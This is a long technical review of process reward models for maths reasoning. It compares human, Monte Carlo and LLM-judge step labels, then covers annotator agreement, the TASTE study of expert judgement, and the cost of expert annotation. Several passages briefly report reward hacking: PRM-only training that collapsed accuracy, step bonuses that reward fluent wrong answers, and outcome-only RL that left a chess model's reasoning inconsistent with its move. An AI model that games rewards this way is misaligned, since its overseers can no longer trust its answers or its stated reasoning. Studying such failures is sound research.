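Whether a step is correct depends only on the problem and the steps before it, but the chance of still reaching the right answer also depends on who continues. A strong solver who reads "there are 34 multiples of 3" may recount and correct the count, while a weak solver may fail after a flawless start. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish value models, which predict the chance of success from a given point, from process reward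 models (PRMs), which judge whether the step itself is correct.

Other definitions mix the two. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a 2022 definition by Uesato and colleagues, which counts a step as a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if the solution can no longer succeed without revising it. Strict definitions can also conflict with each other. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a system that translates each step into the proof language Lean and flags the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. Its developers suspect that this convention explains most of their model's shortfall on the ProcessBench test, but they haven't checked. The system also makes plain mistakes. It marked one sound step as wrong because the Lean translation gave a theorem's name in a form that the software didn't accept.

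A PRM gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If the label $\ell_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss for a solution with $K$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\ell_i \log r_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

If a step gets a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if its label is "correct" and 2.30 if it is "wrong". To rank whole solutions, developers usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest one.

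### Three sources of step labels

The best-known human labels are in OpenAI's PRM800K (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*), a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

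The team mostly showed the labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored well with the current process reward model (PRM), since the PRM would learn little from obvious mistakes. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the labellers, each label on solutions selected this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones.

The finished PRM chose among many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On recent science and maths exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

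*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without people, using Monte Carlo estimation, i.e. estimating a chance by repeated sampling. A language model called the completer takes the solution up to the step in question and finishes it $N$ times. If $k$ of these completions reach the right answer, the step's two possible labels are

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0\end{cases}$$

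Suppose the completer continues eight times from the wrong count of 34 multiples of 3, and three of the completions correct the mistake and end in 47. The wrong step then gets a hard label of 1 (correct) and a soft label of 0.375. The opposite error occurs when the first step in an olympiad problem is correct but the completer can't solve the problem. All eight completions fail, so both labels are 0 and the correct step counts as wrong.

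Extra completions make it less likely that a correct step is labeled wrong, but more likely that a wrong step is labeled correct. If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the step will get a hard label of "correct" 34% of the time with four completions and 57% of the time with eight. The manual check of 160 GSM8K steps in *Math-Shepherd* fits this pattern. Hard labels were right 86% of the time with four completions, and accuracy fell as the number of completions grew.

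The third source is an LLM judge, which reads the solution and marks each step directly. This takes far less computation than Monte Carlo labelling, which requires 80 continuations for a ten-step solution with eight completions per step. But the judge has to recognise the mistake, and some judgements about steps are vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports two audits of such labels for a system that answers questions by searching documents. In the first, the researchers labelled 50 solutions themselves and agreed with the judge 84% of the time. The second used a frontier model and measured agreement by kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for search steps and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the second audit, and the question was whether a step added useful information, which is more subjective than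 whether it was true.

### Comparing the three sources

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. They used both automatic methods to label the same 860,000 solutions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The human labels came from 264,000 samples in PRM800K.

They ran two tests. The first, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 solutions, and the PRM has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The score combines $a$, the accuracy on solutions with an error, and $b$, the accuracy on solutions without one:

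$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A PRM that approves everything has an $a$ of 0 and so scores 0. In the second test, best-of-8, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and the PRM chose one, which was graded only on its final answer.

| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
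| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | – | 66.2% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, despite being the smallest set. In the best-of-8 test, the order of the first three rows reversed, and no PRM beat majority voting.

On ProcessBench, the performance of the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels varied by dataset. It had the best score of all on GSM8K, 74.0 against 68.2 with human labels. On Omni-MATH it scored only 19.8 against 44.3, and it approved just 54.4% of the fully correct solutions. This would be expected if Monte Carlo labelling had marked many good steps in hard problems as wrong. By contrast, the PRM trained on the judge's labels approved 95.4% of correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 22.3% of the errors.

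Only the comparison between the judge and Monte Carlo isolates the labelling method, because the human labels cover different problems, with solutions written by a different model.

### Why the two tests disagree

Best-of-8 rewards a PRM for not penalising bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Suppose one solution to the counting problem contains two miscounts but still arrives at the correct answer, 47, while another has the right counts but omits the subtraction for the overlap and arrives at 53. A PRM that detects the miscounts but not the missing subtraction will choose the wrong answer, 53, whereas one that only detects which answers are likely to be right will choose 47.

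Most PRMs at the time were closer to the second kind. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the ProcessBench solutions that combine a correct answer with a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of these cases, and one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the last step usually contains the answer, these models behaved largely like outcome reward models.

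The method of combining step scores also matters. A Monte Carlo score estimates the chance that the whole solution will reach the correct answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times. For example, five steps that each score 0.8 multiply to 0.33. Using only the last step's score worked better than multiplying them for process reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on other labels.

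The reversed order in the best-of-8 test is weak evidence, because only one point separates the three sources there, compared with 16 points on ProcessBench. The result against majority voting also depends on the set-up. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on four benchmarks, ranking answers by their lowest step score, and the PRM800K model beat majority voting by 69.3% to 68.7%. *Math-Shepherd*'s earlier claim that its automatic labels outperformed PRM800K on MATH needs similar caution, because the comparison measured only how often each PRM chose a correct answer.

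### Cleaning the automatic labels

The two automatic methods make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same solutions and kept only those where both methods agreed on the location of the first error. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the remaining solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

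For their final models, they filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the much larger model that had served as its judge. The PRM also beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks.

Hard and soft labels did about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. A good step from which only three of eight completions succeed has a soft label of 0.375, which trains the PRM to give it a low score. Requiring more than one successful completion for a "correct" label made results worse.

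In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a weak and a strong completer instead of a judge and kept only the steps on which the two completers' labels matched. On 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's 83.4%, while the labels they agreed on were 94.1% accurate. With this filter, 5,000 samples performed about as well as 300,000 ordinary Monte Carlo samples and took 1/45 of the computing time to produce. However, such filters may favour easy steps, since two labellers are most likely to agree on those.

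#### Correcting for the completer's ability

Ding and colleagues measured the noise by running Monte Carlo labelling on ProcessBench, where the true location of each error is known. The method got the location wrong in 56.2% of solutions with a Llama completer and 51.8% with a Qwen one. These rates are closer to Math-Shepherd's 86% accuracy than they look, because if each label is right 86% of the time and mistakes are independent, 53% of five-step solutions have at least one wrong label. A check outside mathematics found a similar error rate per step. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people changed 46 of the 450 step labels they reviewed (10.2%).

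A completer that struggles with a problem tends to place the error too early, and one that repairs mistakes tends to place it too late. SCAN, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, corrects for both with a measure called self-confidence, which is the share of the completer's own attempts at the problem that succeed. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each problem 64 or 128 times, and SCAN drops problems with low self-confidence.
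2. Solutions with a right answer count as correct throughout, without a check of their steps.
3. Solutions with a wrong answer go through Monte Carlo labelling, with eight completions per step.
4. For the two steps just before the apparent error, SCAN divides the soft label by the self-confidence and caps the result at 1.

If three of eight completions succeed and the model normally solves the problem half the time, the label becomes 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. In the ProcessBench check, the share of solutions with a misplaced error fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. SCAN needs only 6% of the usual computation, mostly because of the second rule. But that rule also labels the solution with the miscounted 47 as fully correct, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In a small test, their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical ones.

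#### Discounting completions that repair the step

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with recoveries more directly in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. An LLM judge checks whether each successful completion explicitly corrected the step in question, and those that did no longer count as successes. In the counting example, all three recoveries would no longer count, and the hard label for "34 multiples of 3" would change to "wrong".

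They then trained a PRM in several rounds. Whenever its score differed from a label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score for the next round. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101, and the solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. Training on the corrected labels lowered the score to 42.6, and the full method lowered it to 35.8.

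The studies used different benchmarks and answer-writing models for best-of-8, so the lead over majority voting is a fairer comparison than raw accuracy.

| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 lead over majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 264,000 | 56.5 | −1.3 points |
| Consensus filter | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | +1.4 points |
| SCAN | 197,000 | 59.1 | +1.4 points |
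| Noise-aware learning | 128,000 | 57.4 | +0.1 points |

Cleaned automatic labels therefore match PRM800K at finding errors, and the large filtered set does much better. The gains in choosing answers remain small.

### Are step labels worth their cost?

There is little evidence that step labels help if the only aim is to get more answers right. Zhang and colleagues compared their largest process reward model (PRM) with an outcome reward model of the same size, and the two scored almost the same on best-of-8, at 69.3% and 68.9%. But on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in reasoning steps, the PRM scored 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9.

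Step scores helped in early reinforcement learning. In *Math-Shepherd*, training with them raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step scores and to 31.3% with the outcome model. However, that outcome model was learned, whereas developers now check final answers with a program.

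Training a model on PRM rewards alone can destroy its accuracy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports three runs that trained Qwen3-1.7B without an answer key, each with a different PRM providing the reward. Within 40 training steps, accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% in one run and to 0% in the other two. Other researchers therefore give the answer check priority over the PRM. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that PRMs are learned models and open to reward hacking, and uses the verifier to control when step scores apply.

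*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that bonuses for good steps can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. It proposes centring the step scores of each prompt's wrong rollouts by subtracting their mean. Three wrong rollouts with step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Better wrong attempts still rank above worse ones, but their bonuses average zero.

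#### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

The strongest evidence against paying for step labels comes from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), in which Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to judge solutions. The model reasons in writing, labels each step and then gives a verdict on whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that verdict. Since GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, training also reinforces the step labels that accompany a correct verdict.

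The judge's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 with 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on 1.5 million filtered samples had reached 78.3, and Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted as a judge, reached 79.3.

Fan and colleagues derive a condition for when this should work:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

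The left side is the information that the judge's written reasoning $Z$ carries about the true step labels $Y$. $R$ is the information the model has extracted before it starts to reason, and $D$ is whether the answer is right. The first term on the right measures how uncertain $D$ is at that point. The second grows with the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about $D$ that would remain even if all the step labels were known. With one bit of initial uncertainty, a 10% error rate and 0.2 bits remaining, the reasoning must carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the steps.

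The guarantee weakens when a judge can guess the outcome without checking the steps, or when the steps are weak evidence of the outcome. The second problem is common in tasks where a model uses tools over many turns. On those tasks, the method raised accuracy in finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), published the same month, appears to contradict this. It concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors, and a PRM trained on automatically derived labels scored very low in its tests. The results probably differ because Fan and colleagues' judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When they used their 3,200 outcome labels to train two older methods that skip this reasoning, the scores were 28.6 and 26.7.

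Judges that write out their reasoning are slow, however. Ding and colleagues found that a PRM that only outputs scores could score 44 solutions per second, while a similar-sized judge that reasons at length scored 0.5. A developer who wants to score every rollout may still prefer to train a fast PRM, perhaps on labels from a slow judge.

#### When the reasoning itself matters

Outcome rewards can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to analyse chess positions in a fixed format, so that a program could check each claim against a chess engine. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final move raised how often the model chose the best move from 21.2% to 53.4%. But the average error in its estimated chances of winning grew from 0.310 to 0.452, and the share of positions in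 which it recommended the move it had rated highest fell from 96.1% to 72.1%.

When the reward also covered the intermediate claims, the model found the best move 53.6% of the time, the error fell to 0.218, and consistency rose to 97.8%. The same pattern appeared in GSM8K arithmetic. Checking the steps therefore made the explanations more reliable for anyone who reads or audits them, without lowering accuracy. But a program did the checking, and most reasoning can't be reduced to claims that a program can verify.

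Human step labels are hardest to replace in evaluation. The progress from 40.1 to 85.2 on ProcessBench is measurable only because experts marked the errors in its solutions. Marking them was difficult even for experts. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators and added up to two more if the first three disagreed. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed on where the first error was.

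## How far human judgements can be trusted

Even the doctoral-level annotators who labelled ProcessBench often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong, although that question usually has a definite answer. Agreement is harder to reach when people judge which of two explanations is better. Most preference data has no answer key, so researchers judge its labels by how often annotators agree. High agreement means another annotator would probably have given the same label, but it doesn't prove the label is right, because people can share a mistake.

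### Agreement and chance

Suppose two annotators check the same 100 reasoning steps and mark each one as sound or faulty.

| | Second annotator: sound | Second annotator: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: sound** | 85 | 5 |
| **First annotator: faulty** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 steps. But each of them calls 90% of the steps sound, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

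$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If sound and faulty steps had been equally common, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The lower figure reflects a real weakness, since when one annotator marked a step as faulty, the other agreed only half the time.

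For a choice between two answers, chance agreement is usually close to 50%. The annotators who compared answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. If every pair has a truly better answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability $a$, two annotators agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time.

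When annotators use a scale, researchers often prefer a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives rating $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1. However, a disagreement between −1 and +1 counts as much as one between +1 and +3, although the annotators prefer different answers only in the first case.

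### Mistakes, unclear questions and differences of taste

Suppose an annotator compares two answers that explain to a twelve-year-old why we subtract 6 in the counting problem. One states the rule in two sentences. The other lists the six multiples of 15 and shows that each appears in both counts. An annotator who prefers the short answer may have misread the long one as listing seven numbers, a mistake they would correct on a second reading.

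Another annotator may assume that the child already understands multiples and so find the list unnecessary. The request is unclear on this point, so both readings are reasonable. A third annotator may understand everything and just prefer short explanations.

Majority voting works well when annotators' mistakes are independent. If each annotator is right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. But suppose that 60% of people prefer short explanations and 40% prefer long ones. A majority of three annotators picks the short one 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. More votes make the label more stable, but 40% of people still prefer the long explanation. Similarly, when a question is unclear, the majority label reflects the most common reading and doesn't show that there was another.

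Developers can preserve more information by keeping the individual votes. A reward model trained on a 60–40 split would learn a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which correctly predicts that four people in ten would disagree with the majority. If the developers keep only the majority label, training pushes the pair's scores apart as though everyone had agreed. Even with all the votes, a single score can't show which people prefer which answer.

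### Ratings, choices and written reasons

An annotator can rate each answer separately, choose between two answers, or choose and explain why. Earlier datasets made these methods hard to compare because each dataset used different prompts and answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) contains all three kinds of judgement on the same pairs of answers.

Annotators from Scale AI first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 to +3 and wrote down their reasons. The scale had no zero, which forced annotators to look for small differences, but they could declare both answers too bad to compare. Three to five people judged each pair.

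#### Agreement before and after filtering

The weighted kappa of the raw comparisons was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then took the three most similar ratings for each pair, rounded their average to a whole number, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three ratings differed by more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843. They also removed another 22% of the pairs, whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

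Much of that increase would occur even if the annotators had answered at random. Any five ratings on this scale include at least three on the same side of zero, and ratings on the same side differ by at most two points, so the rule can't remove any pair with five usable ratings. Two random ratings from the same side have an average squared difference of 4/3, compared with 28/3 for two from the whole scale. Three random ratings from one side would thus have a weighted kappa of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

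The filter is stricter for pairs with only three ratings. The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that the annotators weren't guessing. It is also a better guide to how well people agree on such comparisons than the figure of 0.878, which describes ratings selected for being similar.

The performance of models trained on the labels is more convincing evidence of the labels' quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results on the hard chat section of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can tell a good answer from a great one. Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer dataset, and above 80% after training on the HelpSteer2 ratings. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

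#### What comparisons add to ratings

Annotators' preferences between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness ratings, although the annotators had just rated both answers and may have wanted to be consistent. The comparisons still recorded finer distinctions than the ratings, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

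To test whether this detail helps, the researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the different kinds of data. The last row of the table shows Llama's score before this training.

| Training data | RewardBench overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Choices only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
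| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| Choices, with the model writing its verdict as text | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Choices and reasons, both written as text | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| None | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |

When choices are weighted, a pair with a "much better" answer counts three times as much as a pair with a "slightly better" one. Ratings and weighted choices differed by only 0.3 points on about 3,000 test items, which is too little to favour either. Unweighted choices scored lower overall but highest on reasoning, where the test pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Using both ratings and choices gave the highest score, and a further adjustment to that model's weights raised it to 94.1.

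Recording how strongly annotators prefer an answer seems to matter more than whether they rate the answers or compare them. Asking for both a rating and a comparison takes little extra work once annotators have read the two answers. Converting ratings into choices afterwards is a poor substitute for asking annotators to choose. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues got disappointing reward models that way, and they suspect that people judge answers differently when they know they will have to compare them.

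Written reasons were less useful for training. A model that learned to write the annotators' reasons before its verdict scored 1.9 points lower than one that wrote only the verdict. It did better on hard chat but 6 points worse on reasoning. Annotators' explanations may not work through the mathematics or code in enough detail to teach a model to check it. Fan and colleagues' judge also wrote before giving its verdict and improved greatly, but it was rewarded for reaching the right verdict and didn't have to imitate anyone's explanation. Written reasons can still help a person auditing the labels tell whether an odd choice came from a misreading or from taste.

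### Biases that annotators share

Agreement measures can't detect a bias that all the annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, and majority voting can make errors more common. If a confident but wrong answer persuades 60% of annotators, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time. Training then rewards the policy for whatever made the answer persuasive.

Researchers can measure whether the order of the answers influences annotators without knowing which answer is better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have been swayed by what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness ratings also favoured the second answer, but this doesn't settle the question because annotators could see both answers when they rated them. Showing each pair in both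 orders to different people would separate the two explanations.

LLM judges can be much more sensitive to order. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% in early tests with GPT-4 and Claude, compared with 5 points in their own data. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that some recent models still changed their stated probability of a preference by up to 25 percentage points when the order of two research proposals was swapped. Part of this was inconsistency, since the probabilities also changed when the researchers repeated a question in the same order.

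### When experts judge research proposals

*TASTE* mainly tests whether language models can judge research as experienced people do. It covers AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. To build the test, Baig and colleagues first had to find out how far the experts agreed with each other, and they found discouragingly little agreement.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field took part in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks in real use. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They had about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

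The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. Random choices would agree about half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't make the judgements more reliable. Agreement rose clearly above chance only in the less than a fifth of comparisons where researchers were still strongly confident after talking. Even this result is uncertain, because in a breakdown of 58 confident comparisons, 30 came from one person, whose agreement with the others had risen only from 59% to 62%.

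Still, discussion seems to have improved agreement more than averaging did. When the team averaged two partners' first scores, agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% for confident scores before discussion.

#### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
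|---|---|
| Different expectations, e.g. about how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how closely the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings and gaps in knowledge account for about a quarter of the disagreements, and unclear texts or instructions for about a tenth. Disagreements about how much weight to give each consideration are a matter of taste. The largest group doesn't fit any of these three descriptions well. For example, two researchers who expect different results from an experiment disagree about a fact, but nobody can say who is right until someone runs the experiment.

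In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while her partner found it unoriginal. Each understood the other's argument, and neither changed their ranking. A third annotator could have broken the tie, but the resulting label would have hidden that the two still disagreed after discussing the proposal.

#### What the 77% means

For the final test, the team kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals.

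Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. Many pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. The more common measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

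The 77% therefore applies to the clear cases left after the team set aside most of the judgements. Before discussion and filtering, agreement was 53%. Each label also records a single researcher's preference, so a model's "accuracy" on the test is how often it agrees with that person.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The others scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Because the test had only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the results are weak evidence of which model is better.

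The scores were low partly because models and researchers were judging different things. Both had instructions to pay little attention to how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often relied on this. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, much closer to the human estimate.

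The researchers tended to choose proposals that the models rated as more novel and less feasible. This may reflect good judgement, or a liking for new ideas that a policy trained on such labels would learn to satisfy.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Six minutes is short for judging a research proposal, but the researchers could discuss and revise their scores. The study therefore compares models with quick expert opinions that were partly corrected through discussion.

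### What expertise adds

Expertise lets an annotator notice what others would miss, such as a false step in an olympiad proof or an experiment that someone has already done. It helps most when a judgement has a right answer and a second expert can check it. Zhu and Kang corrected their database queries this way, but the same procedure can't settle how much novelty is worth.

Two side experiments by Baig and colleagues show that expert preferences can be unreliable without such checks. In the first, researchers compared paraphrased human proposals with ones written by a language model, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. Each kind of proposal won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the win rate would probably have been similar even if one set of proposals had been better.

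In the second, the team entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team had picked these two from 40, so the result shows what a model can produce when people choose from its output. It also shows that experienced reviewers, with up to 30 minutes to read, can find a machine's proposal comparable to their colleagues'. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of a quick review and partly to the quality of the proposals.

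*TasteVal* (2026) scores judgements about experiments against how the experiments turn out, and the best model does better than the human experts. A model may predict results well and still not share researchers' views on which results matter, so this finding is compatible with the low scores on *TASTE*. Where it is practical to run the experiment, its outcome is a safer source of training labels than human opinion.

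Baig and colleagues recommend giving experts questions from their own narrow area when opinions are the only evidence available. Some of their ten researchers had judged proposals outside their own speciality, and many of the disagreements concerned how a particular technique would behave. Specialists are more likely to know the earlier results, but a panel of them may also share their field's assumptions.

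## What expert annotation costs and how it is stretched

Specialists' time is expensive, and each label takes more of it as models improve. A weak model makes mistakes that most readers can see, such as answering 8 to the counting problem. Once training has removed these, the remaining mistakes are rarer and subtler, so answers take longer to check and fewer people can recognise the errors. A second expert often has to check the answer too, because non-experts can't tell whether the first expert was right.

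The total cost is a simple product:

$$C = N \times h \times w \times k$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $h$ the hours a reviewer spends on each one, $w$ the hourly rate and $k$ the number of reviewers per answer. The two projects below are hypothetical, but recruiters did advertise a rate of $170 an hour for physicists in October 2026.

| | School arithmetic | Research-level physics |
|---|---|---|
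| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours per answer | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Hourly rate | $25 | $170 |
| Reviewers per answer | 1 | 2 |
| **Total cost** | **$25,000** | **$5.1 million** |
| Cost per answer | $2.50 | $510 |
| Share of answers with a mistake | 40% | 5% |
| Cost per mistake found | $6.25 | $10,200 |

Checking a physics answer costs 204 times as much. The longer reading time accounts for a factor of 15, the higher rate for 6.8 and the second reviewer for 2. If the two reviewers disagree on one answer in five and a third reviewer has to decide, that adds $510,000.

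The cost per mistake found grows even faster because mistakes are eight times rarer. That row applies if the developer picks answers at random and reviewers miss nothing. Developers can lower this cost by sending reviewers the answers most likely to contain a hidden mistake, as Lightman and colleagues did for PRM800K.

### What experts earn

Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train AI models. They were offering condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays these figures, adds that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

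Most of this work pays far less. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026), a job board that collects listings from dozens of platforms, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical advertised rates between $35 and $150. A contractor who gets only a few hours a week earns little even at a high rate.

Pay also varies widely for similar work. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median pay of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so the two companies may be hiring for different tasks. Still, readers can't reliably tell who did the work from the label "expert-annotated" on a dataset.

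Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. The Information reported this in July from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the report in Chinese. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which comes to roughly $409 million for the half-year. At $50 an hour, that would pay for about 8 million hours of work. A developer who hired the physicists above through a company with the same split would pay about $7.65 million instead of $5.1 million.

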